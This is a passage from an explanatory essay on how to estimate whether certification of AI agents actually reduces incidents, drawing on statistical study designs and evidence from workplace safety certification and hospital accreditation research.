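Dyreborg and colleagues acknowledge that workplaces may also have improved while preparing for certification, in which case some of the early gap would be an effect of the scheme. AI certification raises the same difficulty, since companies in the AIUC-1 process fix weaknesses before they receive the certificate. An analyst who measures the "before" rate during those repairs will underestimate what the process achieved.

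Selection can work in both directions at once. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) analysed a survey of 5,147 Spanish firms and found that certification was more common in dangerous industries. In construction, 45% of firms were certified, with about 150 minor accidents per 1,000 employees. In public administration and education, the figures were 29% and 18. But within construction, certified firms had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and uncertified ones had 186.

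AI agents could follow the same pattern. Operators whose agents handle payments may be under more pressure to certify than those whose agents recommend films, and among payment companies, the most careful may certify first. Whether the certified group looks better or worse overall would then depend on how many agents of each type it contains.

### Who leaves the certified group

Selection continues after operators apply. An applicant that fails the audit usually stays in the uncertified group, and its incidents count toward that group's rate. The comparison is fair if it is used only to claim that certificate holders have fewer incidents, but it is misleading as evidence of how applying affects an operator, because the certifier has kept the applicants with the worst prospects out of the certified group. Publishing the incident rate for all applicants, including those who failed, would avoid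 this problem.

Withdrawn certificates can distort the figures more. Suppose the certifier in the invented example withdraws the certificates of three of the five agents that had serious incidents, then counts only the certificates still in force on 31 December. The certified group now has 2 incidents among 497 agents, or 0.4%. If the certifier also moves the three agents to the uncertified group, that group has 153 incidents among 5,003 agents, or 3.06%. The advertised reduction rises from 67% to 87%, although no agent has become safer.

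As with certificates issued partway through the year, each incident counts toward the group the agent was in at the time. Lapsed certificates need more care, because an operator that expects trouble may not renew. If its agent has an incident two months after the lapse, the operator's problems may have begun while the agent was still certified. A certifier can show how much this matters by reporting incidents for a fixed period after a certificate ends.

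Firms that leave a program are not always worse than those that stay. King and Lenox found little evidence that firms leaving Responsible Care differed from other members. The trade association had not expelled anyone for breaking the codes, and Edelman cites a report that TRUSTe revoked only two certificates in ten years. A certifier that never removes anyone does not improve its statistics by dropping bad operators, but buyers also learn less from its badge. Removing bad operators is part of a certifier's job, so it should report the effect of removals separately, without creating a reason to avoid them.

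An operator can also certify only its safest system, as AIUC-1 allows. Suppose each of 100 companies has one agent that gives out opening hours, with a 1% chance of an incident each year, and one that pays refunds, with a 3% chance. If they all certify only the first, certified agents will have a third of the incident rate of uncertified ones, even though the same companies run both. An analyst would have to compare agents that do the same work, because comparing companies of similar size and quality would leave the gap in place.

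### What adjustment can remove

Analysts usually adjust for such differences by comparing certified and uncertified agents within groups of similar agents. They might compare refund agents at small shops, do the same at large banks, and combine the results. This removes the part of the gap that comes from the operator's size and industry and the agent's use, provided that each group contains both certified and uncertified agents. If every agent at a large bank is certified, the data contain no uncertified agents at large banks for comparison.

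The adjustment can strengthen or weaken the association. Among the Spanish firms, certification was only weakly associated with fewer minor accidents before any adjustment, and the association could have been due to chance. When Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues adjusted for industry, it became about 50% stronger and statistically significant. It weakened when they added company size, because larger firms had fewer minor accidents per employee and, in several industries, were more likely to be certified. Even the full model explained less than 5% of the variation in minor accidents, so most of what made one firm safer than another was not in the data.

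In the invented example, the gap would disappear if the analyst could compare equally careful operators, but no register records how careful an operator is. Adjusting for an operator's size and industry helps only to the extent that they correlate with how careful it is.

Estimates of Responsible Care's effect can depend heavily on how researchers adjust for differences between members and non-members. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran matched plants on observable characteristics, they estimated that membership prevented 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. A method meant to remove unobserved differences as well produced an estimate of 2.99, more than four times as high. Either the matched plants still differed in important ways or the second method overcorrected.

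Analysts cannot know in advance whether the remaining bias favours the certificate, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains. Firms that would have cut pollution anyway make a programme look better than it is, while firms that join because they are struggling make it look worse.

An analyst can also adjust for too much. Suppose certification leads operators to have an employee approve large refunds, and this prevents incidents. Comparing only agents with the same approval rules would then remove part of certification's real effect from the estimate. The safest characteristics to adjust for are those that operators had before they began preparing for certification.

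### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

Analysts can calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would need to be to explain a gap entirely. The factor has to be more common in one group than in the other, and it has to raise the risk of an incident. If it is *a* times as common among uncertified agents and multiplies their risk by *b*, the largest rate ratio it can produce by itself is

*a* × *b* ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1)

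The E-value, a measure from epidemiology, is the strength at which the factor could just explain the gap if *a* and *b* were equal. In the invented example, certified agents have a third of the incident rate of uncertified ones, so the uncertified rate is 3 times as high. Setting both *a* and *b* to *E* gives *E*² ÷ (2*E* − 1) = 3, and therefore

*E* = 3 + √(3 × 2) ≈ 5.4

A hidden factor could explain the whole gap if it were about 5.4 times as common among uncertified agents as among certified ones and made incidents 5.4 times as likely. Either number can be smaller if the other is larger. In the mixture of careful and ordinary operators, for example, ordinary operators are only 4.25 times as common among uncertified agents (85% against 20%), but their incident rate is nine times that of careful operators.

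An E-value of 5.4 is fairly high, since a single factor associated this strongly with both certification and accidents would be unusual. Even industry was not in the Spanish survey. Construction had about eight times as many minor accidents per employee as public administration and education, but its share of certified firms was only about one and a half times as high. However, the E-value applies to all the unrecorded differences together, and an operator's budget, staff and management could easily bias the comparison in the same direction.

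The result also depends on which ratio the analyst starts from. The rate ratio per conversation, 0.67, has an E-value of only about 2.4. The confidence range for that ratio included 1, so with one year of data, chance could explain the gap without any hidden factor. Problems with detection require a separate check, because the E-value is calculated as if the recorded ratio were right.

### When the gap still helps a buyer

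Defenders of certification can reply that a gap caused entirely by self-selection still helps buyers choose, even if certification has prevented no incidents. In the invented example, a buyer who picks a certified agent at random has an 80% chance of getting a careful operator, compared with 15% for an uncertified agent. Viswanathan and colleagues conclude that OHSAS 18001 certification is a credible indicator of above-average safety. Although Bureau Veritas sells such certificates, its argument that they are a good indicator "either way" is sound for a customer choosing between suppliers.

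This argument requires good operators to be more likely than bad ones to hold the certificate. Edelman derives this condition from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. In the invented example, 35% of careful operators' agents are certified and 2.3% of ordinary operators' agents are, so a certificate is evidence that an agent's operator is careful. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew only this should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

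The certificate is also less useful to a buyer who already knows the relevant facts. A bank that has inspected a vendor's logs and spoken to its engineers may know more about how careful the vendor is than it could learn from the certificate. The certificate is more useful to a small shop that cannot make these checks.

A certificate can also become a weaker indicator of low risk as more operators obtain it. Suppose an insurer offers a discount to certificate holders, and operators respond by certifying another 1,000 ordinary agents. The incident rate of certified agents rises from 1% to about 2.6%, while the uncertified rate falls slightly to 2.9%. The certified rate was 67% lower than the uncertified rate the year before, but is now only 8% lower. An insurer that based its discount on the old figure would lose money.

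If the government then makes certification compulsory and every operator passes, all 5,500 agents hold the certificate and their incident rate is 2.8%, the same as the whole market's rate before. Buyers can no longer use the certificate to find careful operators. A compulsory scheme can still be worthwhile if it refuses the worst systems or makes operators improve.

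## Study designs that can isolate the effect of certification

Nobody can observe how many incidents certified operators would have had without the certificate, so every study estimates this from a comparison, such as the operators' own past or similar operators that stayed uncertified. The designs below are ordered roughly from the weakest comparison to the strongest. The strongest design assigns certification at random, so careful operators are equally likely to be in either group.

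### Preparing, audit and certificate

Certification could prevent incidents in three ways. An operator preparing for the audit fixes weaknesses that would make it fail the audit. During the audit, outsiders may find weaknesses that the operator missed. After certification, the operator has an incentive to keep the certificate and usually has to continue testing and reporting.

If most of the benefit of certification comes from preparing for it, a government could publish the standard with a free checklist and save the cost of audits. If most of the benefit comes from the audit itself, surprise inspections might work as well as certificates.

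A study that starts the "after" period on the certificate's date can easily miss the effect of preparing for certification. HITRUST's *Assessment Handbook* (2026) describes an optional "readiness assessment", in which an organisation looks for gaps and closes them before an outside assessor tests it. It would be much better to start the "after" period when that work begins, and a certifier could ask each applicant for the date.

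### Before and after, with a comparison group

This design compares the change among operators that became certified with the change among those that did not. Economists call it difference-in-differences. Here is an invented case, separate from the earlier example:

| | Incident rate, year before | Incident rate, year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 4% | 2% | −2 points |
| Uncertified | 5% | 3.5% | −1.5 points |

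The incident rate of certified agents halved, falling by 2 points. The rate for uncertified agents fell by 1.5 points over the same period, perhaps because the underlying models got better. That leaves 0.5 points as a possible effect of certification. A certifier that looked only at its own clients would report that certification halved their incidents.

The subtraction removes any constant difference between the groups, including how careful the operators have always been. It works if the certified group would have changed as much without certification as the uncertified group did, but that change can be measured in percentage points or as a proportion. The uncertified rate fell by 30%. The same proportional fall would have taken the certified group from 4% to 2.8%, which makes the estimated effect of certification 0.8 points instead of 0.5. Analysts should choose between the two calculations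 before they see the data.

Chance also matters more here than in a simple comparison, because all four rates are uncertain. With 500 certified and 5,000 uncertified agents, the 95% range around the estimated benefit of 0.5 points would run from a benefit of about 2.8 points to a harm of about 1.8 points.

An analyst can test the main assumption by checking whether the two groups' rates were already moving apart in the years before anyone prepared for certification. If they were, they would probably have continued to do so without certification. The analyst can also examine incidents that the standard does not cover. If a security certificate appears to reduce false promises about refunds as much as it reduces data leaks, something other than the certificate is probably responsible.

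Certification can also change what operators write down. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, 2012), testimony to the US Congress, describes how a similar effect misled researchers who studied workplace inspections. Inspectors from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, often find a company's injury log incomplete and order it to keep a fuller one, so recorded injuries go up after the visit. In the late 1980s, OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. Researchers can avoid the problem by using records that the inspection does not affect, such as workers' compensation claims.

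The American and Danish studies of workplace safety certificates described earlier both compared adopters with similar non-adopters over time, but their results differ. In the American study, Viswanathan and colleagues estimated a 20% fall in all injury and illness cases and a 24% fall in cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work. In the Danish study, Dyreborg and colleagues found almost no change in the gap in severe accidents between adopters and non-adopters, and no improvement in all reportable accidents.

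For AI agents, a hosting platform would be a good place to study the effect of certification. Thousands of companies might build customer service agents on the same platform, and some of those agents might later get certified. The platform would have conversation logs for both groups in the same format, including logs from before anyone applied. Researchers could sample conversations from each period and have reviewers look for failures without knowing which agents were certified. They should compare agents that run on the same model.

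### Certifying after a bad year

Some operators apply for a certificate because something has just gone wrong. Their incident rate will then usually fall even if certification does nothing, because a very bad year is partly due to bad luck that rarely recurs. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose 1,000 operators all have the same underlying rate of two incidents a year. In a given year, about 143 will have four or more by chance, averaging 4.5 each. If those 143 then get certified and certification has no effect, they can still expect to average two incidents the next year, which the certifier could report as a 56% fall.

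Adding a comparison group makes this worse. The other 857 operators averaged about 1.6 incidents because they were lucky, and their average should also return to two. Certified operators would seem to improve while uncertified ones seemed to get worse.

Levine notes that workplace injury rates tend to drop soon after a spike, such as one caused by a serious accident. If the accident prompted the inspection, the later drop is weak evidence that the inspection worked. A sudden peak in incidents just before certification, in a group whose earlier record was ordinary, is a sign of the same problem. With several years of earlier data, an analyst can measure improvement from the operators' usual rate instead of from the peak. It also helps to compare them with uncertified operators that had an equally bad year.

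Entry requirements can also make certification look effective when it isn't. OSHA runs Voluntary Protection Programs that recognise workplaces with good safety systems, and members have injury rates far below their industries' averages. But a below-average rate is a condition for joining and staying. Levine imagines 100 firms with average injury rates that adopt the programme's methods, which in this example have no effect. Two years later, some firms have lower rates by chance, and only these can join. The members then have a low injury rate and a record of improvement, both due to luck. An AI certifier that accepts only applicants with no incidents in the past year would get the same misleading results. To avoid this, a study has to follow every applicant that started preparing, including those that never qualified.

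### A break in a long series

If a government makes certification compulsory, there may soon be no uncertified operators left for comparison. Researchers can then use an interrupted time series. They record the incident rate every month for a long period, project the earlier trend past the date the rule took effect, and check whether the actual rate differs from the projection.

Comparing average incident rates for the years before and after certification can mistake an existing decline for an effect of certification. If incidents per conversation fall by 5% every month, the second year's rate will be 46% lower than the first's even if certification has no effect. Projecting the earlier trend forward accounts for this decline, but only isolates the effect of certification if nothing else changed on the same date and the old trend would have continued. Both conditions are hard to meet with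 AI systems, because a single model update can change the incident rate of thousands of agents overnight.

If the break begins before the rule takes effect, operators may have been preparing for it, in which case the analyst can leave those months out of the trend. A break that also appears in countries without the rule suggests a different cause. Researchers have used this design to study the accreditation of hospitals, which change more slowly than AI systems.

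The EU AI Act's postponed duties will reach some kinds of high-risk system in December 2027 and the others in August 2028, so for eight months the second group could serve as a comparison for the first. But the duty to report serious incidents is tied to the same dates, so recorded incidents may jump just as the assessments begin. Researchers would need a data source that already exists and will not change, such as complaints to consumer organisations, and would have to start collecting from it well before December 2027.

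### A rule that makes some operators certify

An instrument is something that leads some operators to get certified but has no other effect on their incidents. Purchasing rules are a promising one. According to Nexurion's *HITRUST CSF*, a vendor's guide, most American health insurers' contracts that ask for "HITRUST certified" suppliers mean the r2, the most demanding of HITRUST's general certificates. A supplier may therefore hold the certificate because its customers require it rather than because it is unusually careful.

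Suppose one group of hospitals starts to require certificates from suppliers of AI agents and a similar group does not. A year later, 60% of the first group's suppliers and 20% of the second group's are certified. Their incident rates are 2.4% and 2.8%. Here the analyst compares all suppliers in each group, whether certified or not. The rule raised the certified share by 40 percentage points and lowered the incident rate by 0.4 points, so the estimated effect of certification is

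0.4 ÷ 0.40 = 1 percentage point

This is the average effect on suppliers that got certified because of the rule, excluding those that would have applied anyway and those that refused. A regulator considering a mandate would find this estimate more useful than one based on volunteers.

The estimate depends on the assumption that the rule affects incidents only through certification, which can easily be wrong. Hospitals that require a certificate may also require an employee to approve every change to a patient's record. If this precaution lowers the incident rate by 0.2 points, it accounts for half of the estimated effect. The error is larger when the rule does less to raise the certified share. If the rule had raised that share by only 5 points, the same precaution would have added 4 points to the estimate (0.2 ÷ 0.05). Careless suppliers may also move to hospitals that don't require a certificate.

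Some tests can show that an instrument is invalid, though none can prove that it is valid. One test is whether the two groups of suppliers had similar incident rates before the rule. A more informative test looks at suppliers that were already certified, because the rule did not change their status. If their incidents also fell more than those of certified suppliers in the other group, the rule must have reduced incidents in some way other than through certification. An Israeli study has used an instrument to estimate the effect of security certification.

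A large buyer of AI systems could require certification in some regions a year before others, and collect incident reports from all suppliers on the same terms throughout. It should keep its other purchasing conditions unchanged during that year.

### Just above and just below the pass mark

A regression discontinuity design compares operators that score just above the pass mark with those that score just below it. The two groups are probably about equally careful, but only the first gets the certificate. If incident rates change smoothly with the score except for a sudden drop at the pass mark, the certificate is the likely cause.

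HITRUST is one of the few certifiers whose rules would allow researchers to compare operators just above and just below the pass mark. It requires a score of at least 83 in every domain (subject area) for its e1 and i1 certificates, and at least 62 for the r2. The r2 usually has a maximum of 75 points, so 62 is about 83% of the maximum. Since one weak domain is enough to fail, researchers would rank operators by their lowest domain score, not their overall average. Operators that miss the mark receive a "validated-only" report, which states that they did not reach the threshold.

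The AI certificate looks even better suited to such a study, because an operator can pass the general assessment but fail the AI part, which has its own pass mark. Among operators that hold the general certificate, researchers could compare those just above the AI pass mark with those just below it.

Even a perfect study of this kind would measure only part of certification's effect, the part that comes from holding the certificate, because operators on both sides of the pass mark have prepared and been assessed. If the study found no drop in incidents at the pass mark, the certifier could fairly reply that the benefit comes from preparing.

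In practice, several things could spoil the comparison:

- **Nudged scores.** In e1 and i1 assessments, the operator and its assessor see each domain's average before they submit it to HITRUST, along with whether it is high enough. Either can reject the results and send the assessment back for more work. There are honest reasons to do so, but an operator at 82 has a much stronger motive than one at 90. The r2 procedure has no such preview, though operators and assessors enter the scores themselves and could do the arithmetic.
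- **Requirements declared irrelevant.** Marking a weak requirement as "not applicable" can keep it out of the average. HITRUST's staff review every such claim, and HITRUST reports that 16% of the queries they raised in 2025 concerned them.
- **Too few narrow results.** The average scores in 2025 were 99.57 for the e1, 98.55 for the i1 and 74.18 for the r2. Most operators are nowhere near the line, although their weakest domain will be closer to it than their average.
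- **Missing outcomes.** HITRUST ties the duty to report a breach to the certified environment, so it may never hear about breaches at operators that narrowly failed. Those operators can also delete the record of their assessment on the same day, if they wish.
- **Scores revised after a breach.** When a certified client has a breach, HITRUST has the relevant requirements scored again as they stood at the time of the failure. A researcher who used the new scores would move operators below the line because they had a breach.

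If many more operators score 83 or 84 than 81 or 82, some of those who passed probably got help reaching the pass mark, and operators with the most determined managers may be overrepresented just above it. Researchers should also check that operators on both sides of the mark are similar in size, industry and past incidents.

The rarity of some outcomes is a harder problem to fix. If HITRUST's breach rate of 0.38% applied just below the passing score and certification halved it, a study would need at least 12,000 environment-years on each side to detect the difference. An AI certifier would do better to count common failures. It could lock each applicant's first score before anyone sees the result, and require all applicants to accept two years of identical monitoring, whether they pass or fail. An operator that fails narrowly and passes three months later should stay in the "below" group,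 so that the analyst can use the first score as an instrument for certification.

### Random inspections in California

The best evidence that outside examiners can prevent harm comes from workplace safety. From 1996 to 2006, California's safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (*Science*, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

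Inspectors often visit workplaces because of an accident or a complaint, so inspected workplaces tend to be more dangerous to begin with. Selecting workplaces at random solves this problem. Studies that rely on matching or statistical adjustment instead can give highly inaccurate results, according to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014).

Injuries fell by 9.4% at inspected workplaces relative to the others, with a 95% range of 2.1% to 17.7%. The cost of injuries fell by 26%, with a wide range of 8.3% to 51.3%. According to Levine's testimony, the decline lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no sign that inspections harmed employment, sales or credit ratings. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

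Levine calls the study a randomised trial, but reviewers at the US Department of Labor classify it as a good non-experimental study and rate its causal evidence as "moderate". The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn the names, so they built the control group from uninspected firms in the same industry and region with at least ten employees. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip firms on the list, and a few of those may have ended up among the controls. The reviewers accept that both groups had similar injury rates and trends before the inspections, and are confident that inspections caused at least part of the decline. Cal/OSHA could easily have avoided the flaw by keeping the full list of candidates, and an AI certifier or regulator that draws names at random should keep its full list.

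The 9.4% reduction in California is a poor guide to the effect of AI certification, because the firms there did not ask for an inspection and the inspectors worked for a regulator that could penalise them. A company that wants a certificate applies when it is ready, prepares for months, and pays the auditor, which may affect how strict the auditor is. Volunteers may also have less room to improve than firms that a regulator picks at random from dangerous industries. But the study leaves out whatever firms did merely because an inspector might come, since both groups faced that possibility. Certification could therefore have a larger effect if operators improve mostly while preparing. Levine says the study did not examine voluntary programmes.

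### Randomising AI certification

Nobody could randomly force companies to become certified, but researchers can randomise things that certifiers, insurers and governments already control.

A certifier such as AIUC could repeat its technical tests monthly instead of quarterly for a random half of its clients, and compare their incidents with those of the other half. Both groups' agents would be certified, so the study would measure the effect of more frequent testing, not the effect of certification itself.

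An insurer could offer free certification to a random half of its uncertified policyholders. The offer would be an unusually good instrument because chance decides who receives it and claims data cover both halves equally. However, many policyholders will decline the offer, and others will get certified without it. Suppose that certification halves a yearly incident rate of 1%, and that 60% of those with the offer get certified, compared with 20% of those without it. The incident rate would be 0.7% in the half with the offer and 0.9% in the other half. Detecting this difference would take about 31,000 deployments in each half, compared with 4,700 if everyone with the offer, and no one else, got certified. Researchers would still need to compare the halves as originally drawn, because counting only the operators that accepted would reintroduce self-selection.

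The start date may be the easiest part of certification to randomise. When a certifier has more applicants than its auditors can handle, it can draw lots to decide who starts now and who waits a year. Because all the operators applied and the draw is random, both groups should contain a similar mix of careful and careless operators. The draw has to happen before operators start preparing for certification. HITRUST already lets applicants reserve a date for its final review, but that review comes after the preparation and the outside assessor's tests, so a lottery for those dates could show only the effect of receiving the certificate earlier. Waiting operators may also start repairs on their own, which would make certification look less effective than it is. Researchers can check for this by asking both groups what they changed and when.

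Shared suppliers could bias the results of all these trials. If a certified company's audit leads a supplier to fix a fault in its platform, uncertified companies on the same platform benefit too, and the difference between the groups shrinks. Assigning whole platforms at random would prevent this, but there may be too few of them for a useful comparison.

A larger trial could separate the three parts of certification by assigning operators to four groups. The incident rates here are invented:

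| What the group receives in the first year | Yearly incident rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 3.0% |
| The standard and help with preparing | 2.3% |
| The same, plus an audit, but no certificate | 2.1% |
| The same, plus the certificate | 2.0% |

In this example, preparing lowers the rate by 0.7 percentage points, the audit by another 0.2 and the certificate by another 0.1. Detecting the effect of preparing would take about 8,300 agents per group, which is ambitious but imaginable for a government programme, while detecting the effect of the certificate would take about 315,000 per group.

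A trial of realistic size would therefore have to count something more common than serious incidents, such as wrong answers in a random sample of conversations. Reviewers who do not know which group an agent belongs to could score a few hundred conversations per agent. A certifier with a few hundred applicants and a waiting list could start such a trial now and find out within a year whether certification makes ordinary mistakes less frequent. The result would not establish that certification prevents serious incidents.

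## What studies of hospital accreditation found

Researchers have measured the effect of hospital accreditation on deaths many times, which they have done for few other kinds of certification. An accreditor sends surveyors to compare a hospital with written standards. The surveyors mostly check whether the hospital has the right staff, equipment and procedures, and look less at how its patients fare. The largest American accreditor, the Joint Commission, makes unannounced visits every 18 to 36 months. It rarely withdraws accreditation, even where government inspectors have found safety violations, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited by the trade news site Healthcare Dive.

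### Accredited and state-inspected hospitals

An American hospital that wants to be paid by Medicare must either get accredited or let a state agency inspect it. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 state-inspected ones, using records of 4.2 million admissions. It adjusted for patients' age, sex, poverty and other illnesses, and for each hospital's size, location and teaching status.

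| | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, six types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The 95% range for the gap in medical deaths runs from 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. That gap would pass an ordinary significance test, but Lam and colleagues set a stricter threshold because they were making four main comparisons. Only the gap in medical readmissions met it. They concluded that accreditation had no meaningful association with deaths.

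Every hospital in this study was inspected, either by a state agency, which visits once a year without warning, or by a private accreditor, which has to visit only once every three years. The study therefore compares private accreditation with public inspection. It cannot show whether either one prevents deaths, because it included no uninspected hospitals. A similar study of AI would compare certified agents with agents that a government regulator had examined.

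### The accreditors' reply

Pellegrini (2019) defended the Joint Commission in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, a column for the American College of Surgeons, arguing that accredited and state-inspected hospitals are too different to compare. Of the state-inspected hospitals, 93% had fewer than 100 beds and none was a major teaching hospital. Large hospitals treat the sickest patients, and billing records do not show how severe an illness was. Small hospitals also rarely perform four of the six operations studied, so the equal death rates after surgery depend almost entirely on hip replacements.

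These are good objections, but they don't make the study evidence for accreditation. Sicker patients would make accredited hospitals look worse than they are. But Lam and colleagues point out that richer hospitals probably choose accreditation, which would make accreditation look better. The sample included 1,216 accredited and 987 state-inspected hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, so comparing only these small hospitals would remove much of the problem with size.

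Pellegrini also applies the gap in medical deaths to three million patients and estimates 12,000 fewer deaths at accredited hospitals. This estimate relies on a comparison that Pellegrini says, in the same column, cannot be made validly. Even if accreditation caused the whole gap, the study's margin of error means the number could be anywhere from 3,000 to 24,000.

Finally, Pellegrini argues that accreditation cannot improve everything, so researchers should study the outcomes it was designed to improve. This is reasonable up to a point, as nobody should expect a rule about storing medicines to reduce deaths from pneumonia. But an accreditor that wants to be judged only on certain outcomes must limit its claims to them, and it should name them before anyone sees the results. For example, HITRUST could fairly ask researchers to judge its AI certificate by security breaches and ignore discriminatory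 loan decisions. It could then advertise fewer breaches if the data supported that, but not fewer AI incidents in general.

### Counting favourable papers

Pellegrini also cites the Joint Commission's own review of the literature. Of 170 papers with a statistical analysis, 135 favoured accreditation or certification, 22 were neutral, 9 had mixed results and 4 were negative.

The count is weaker evidence than it seems. It gives a before-and-after comparison at one hospital as much weight as a study of 4,400 hospitals, and a paper about record-keeping as much weight as one about deaths. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a study that found no effect. If better hospitals are more likely to seek accreditation, most comparisons will favour it even if it has no effect, and adding more papers with the same bias will not correct this.

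Hussein, Pavlova and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, sorted results by type of outcome, which is more informative. They found 76 studies, 21 of which covered a single hospital and only one of which was randomised. The Saudi hospital accreditor appears among the authors' affiliations. More than 55% of the studies were positive, a much lower share than the Joint Commission's 79%. The results varied by outcome:

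- **Mostly better:** following recommended procedures, safety culture, efficiency and length of stay
- **No clear difference:** readmissions and patient satisfaction
- **Contradictory:** deaths and infections caught in hospital
- **Worse:** stress among staff

Hussein and colleagues conclude that accreditation stimulates improvement, although they also call the evidence on causality inconclusive. They argue that everyone still benefits if the improvement came from something else that accreditation prompted. That is true of changes that accreditation did prompt, but it doesn't address the possibility that accredited hospitals would have improved anyway.

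### Comparing accredited hospitals with each other

From 2009 to 2015, Denmark required all its public hospitals to take part in accreditation, which left no unaccredited public hospitals for comparison. Researchers instead compared hospitals by how well they had met the standards. In *Compliance with hospital accreditation and patient mortality*, Falstie-Jensen, Larsson and colleagues (2015) studied 276,980 patients at 11 fully accredited and 20 partially accredited hospitals. At the fully accredited hospitals, 4.14% of patients died within 30 days of admission, compared with 4.28% at the partially accredited ones. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of death were 17% lower at fully accredited hospitals (95% confidence interval 4% to 28%). The unadjusted odds were only about 3% lower, so most of the estimated benefit depends on the adjustment being right.

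A follow-up study, *Consecutive cycles of hospital accreditation* (Falstie-Jensen, Bogh and Johnsen, 2018), compared hospitals with high and low compliance over two rounds of accreditation. Death rates were 3.95% at hospitals with high compliance and 4.39% at those with low compliance. Readmission rates did not differ.

These results suggest that surveyors can tell better hospitals from worse ones, which is useful to patients. They don't show that accreditation improved any hospital, because a well-run hospital may find it easier both to meet the standards and to keep its patients alive.

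*Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compares large American hospitals by accreditor. Its two largest groups were 946 hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and 97 accredited by DNV, which visits every year and also requires a general quality-management certificate. Only one of 24 measures differed significantly between these groups. The death rate from heart failure was 11.1% at Joint Commission hospitals and 11.7% at DNV hospitals. With 24 tests at the usual 5% level, we would expect about one such result by chance. The study also did not adjust the averages for differences between the hospitals. It gives little reason to prefer either accreditor, and it cannot show whether hospitals do better with accreditation than without it.

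### Whether hospitals follow recommended procedures

Studies that follow hospitals over time can separate improvement from differences that already existed at the start. In *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures*, Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues (2011) examined 16 process measures, each the share of eligible patients who received a recommended treatment, such as aspirin after a heart attack. Four of the five authors worked for the Joint Commission.

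Accredited hospitals did better than others in 2004, and the gap had grown by 2008. After adjustment, the overall score rose by 16.1 points at 2,917 hospitals that were accredited throughout and by 12.0 points at 762 that never were. The accredited hospitals improved significantly more on 13 of the 16 measures.

The Joint Commission did not base its accreditation decisions on these scores, so the result isn't circular. But it did require accredited hospitals to collect and submit the data, which gave them a reason to record treatments more carefully. For example, one measure was whether staff had advised heart-failure patients who smoked to quit. Researchers took the answer from medical records, so a hospital could improve its score by writing down advice it had always given. Schmaltz and colleagues leave open whether accreditation causes improvement or is only a marker of hospitals that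 improve.

A Danish study with a similar design found the opposite. *Accreditation and improvement in process quality of care* (Bogh, Falstie-Jensen and colleagues, 2015) covered 27,273 patients with stroke, heart failure or ulcers while accreditation was still voluntary. Scores rose by 13.7 points at hospitals without accreditation and by 9.9 points at accredited ones. The difference is imprecise, with a 95% range of 0.8 to 8.3 points, and was not significant for any single disease.

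When accreditation became compulsory, researchers could compare hospitals that went through it at different times. *Improvement in quality of hospital care during accreditation* (2016) tracked 1.6 million steps of care over 269 weeks. Care was already improving, and overall it did not improve significantly faster during accreditation. It did improve faster for procedures that had been below target, though some of that may be regression to the mean. After accreditation, care continued to improve, but more slowly.

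A related thesis, *Accreditation and the development of process performance measures*, includes interviews with staff at one Danish hospital, who said they had been following most of these procedures before accreditation began. They also said that they had less time for patients and that managers had neglected other improvement projects in favour of accreditation. Similar complaints contributed to the end of the programme. *Accreditation as a management tool* describes that decision as the result of an intense political debate. According to *From accreditation to quality improvement* (2021), several measures of care improved after Denmark replaced accreditation with a new quality programme. This is weak evidence against accreditation, because care had already been improving before the change.

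### Deaths before and after accreditation

A South Korean study shows how easily an existing trend can look like an effect of accreditation. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* (Chun, Lee and Lee, 2020) compared death rates at 183 hospitals newly accredited in 2014, using the three years before accreditation and the three years after. Chun works for the Korean accreditor. Death rates were lower after accreditation for heart attacks and for both main types of stroke, including a fall from 18.5% to 15.8% for strokes caused by bleeding.

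The yearly figures for these strokes are less encouraging:

| Year relative to accreditation | Deaths within 30 days |
|---|---|
| 3 years before | 20.5% |
| 2 years before | 17.9% |
| 1 year before | 17.4% |
| 1 year after | 17.3% |
| 2 years after | 15.8% |
| 3 years after | 14.6% |

Deaths had been falling for years and hardly changed between the last year before accreditation and the first year after it. Heart-attack deaths fell more noticeably after accreditation, from 7.3% to 6.5% in a year. But the patients were also younger, as the share aged 65 or over dropped from 50% to 45% between the two periods. The study had no comparison group to show what happened to similar patients elsewhere, and it warns against careless conclusions about cause.

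Another Korean study, *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals*, did have a comparison group. Heart-attack patients were somewhat less likely to die at accredited hospitals, but readmissions and length of stay were no better.

In Mexico, accreditation seemed to make things worse. Gutiérrez, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, used data from 2000 to 2017. By 2017, 542 of the 962 public hospitals were accredited. In hospitals run by the health ministry or the states, accreditation was followed by an estimated increase of 1.28 deaths per 1,000 discharges. However, the rate of hospital-acquired bloodstream infections fell.

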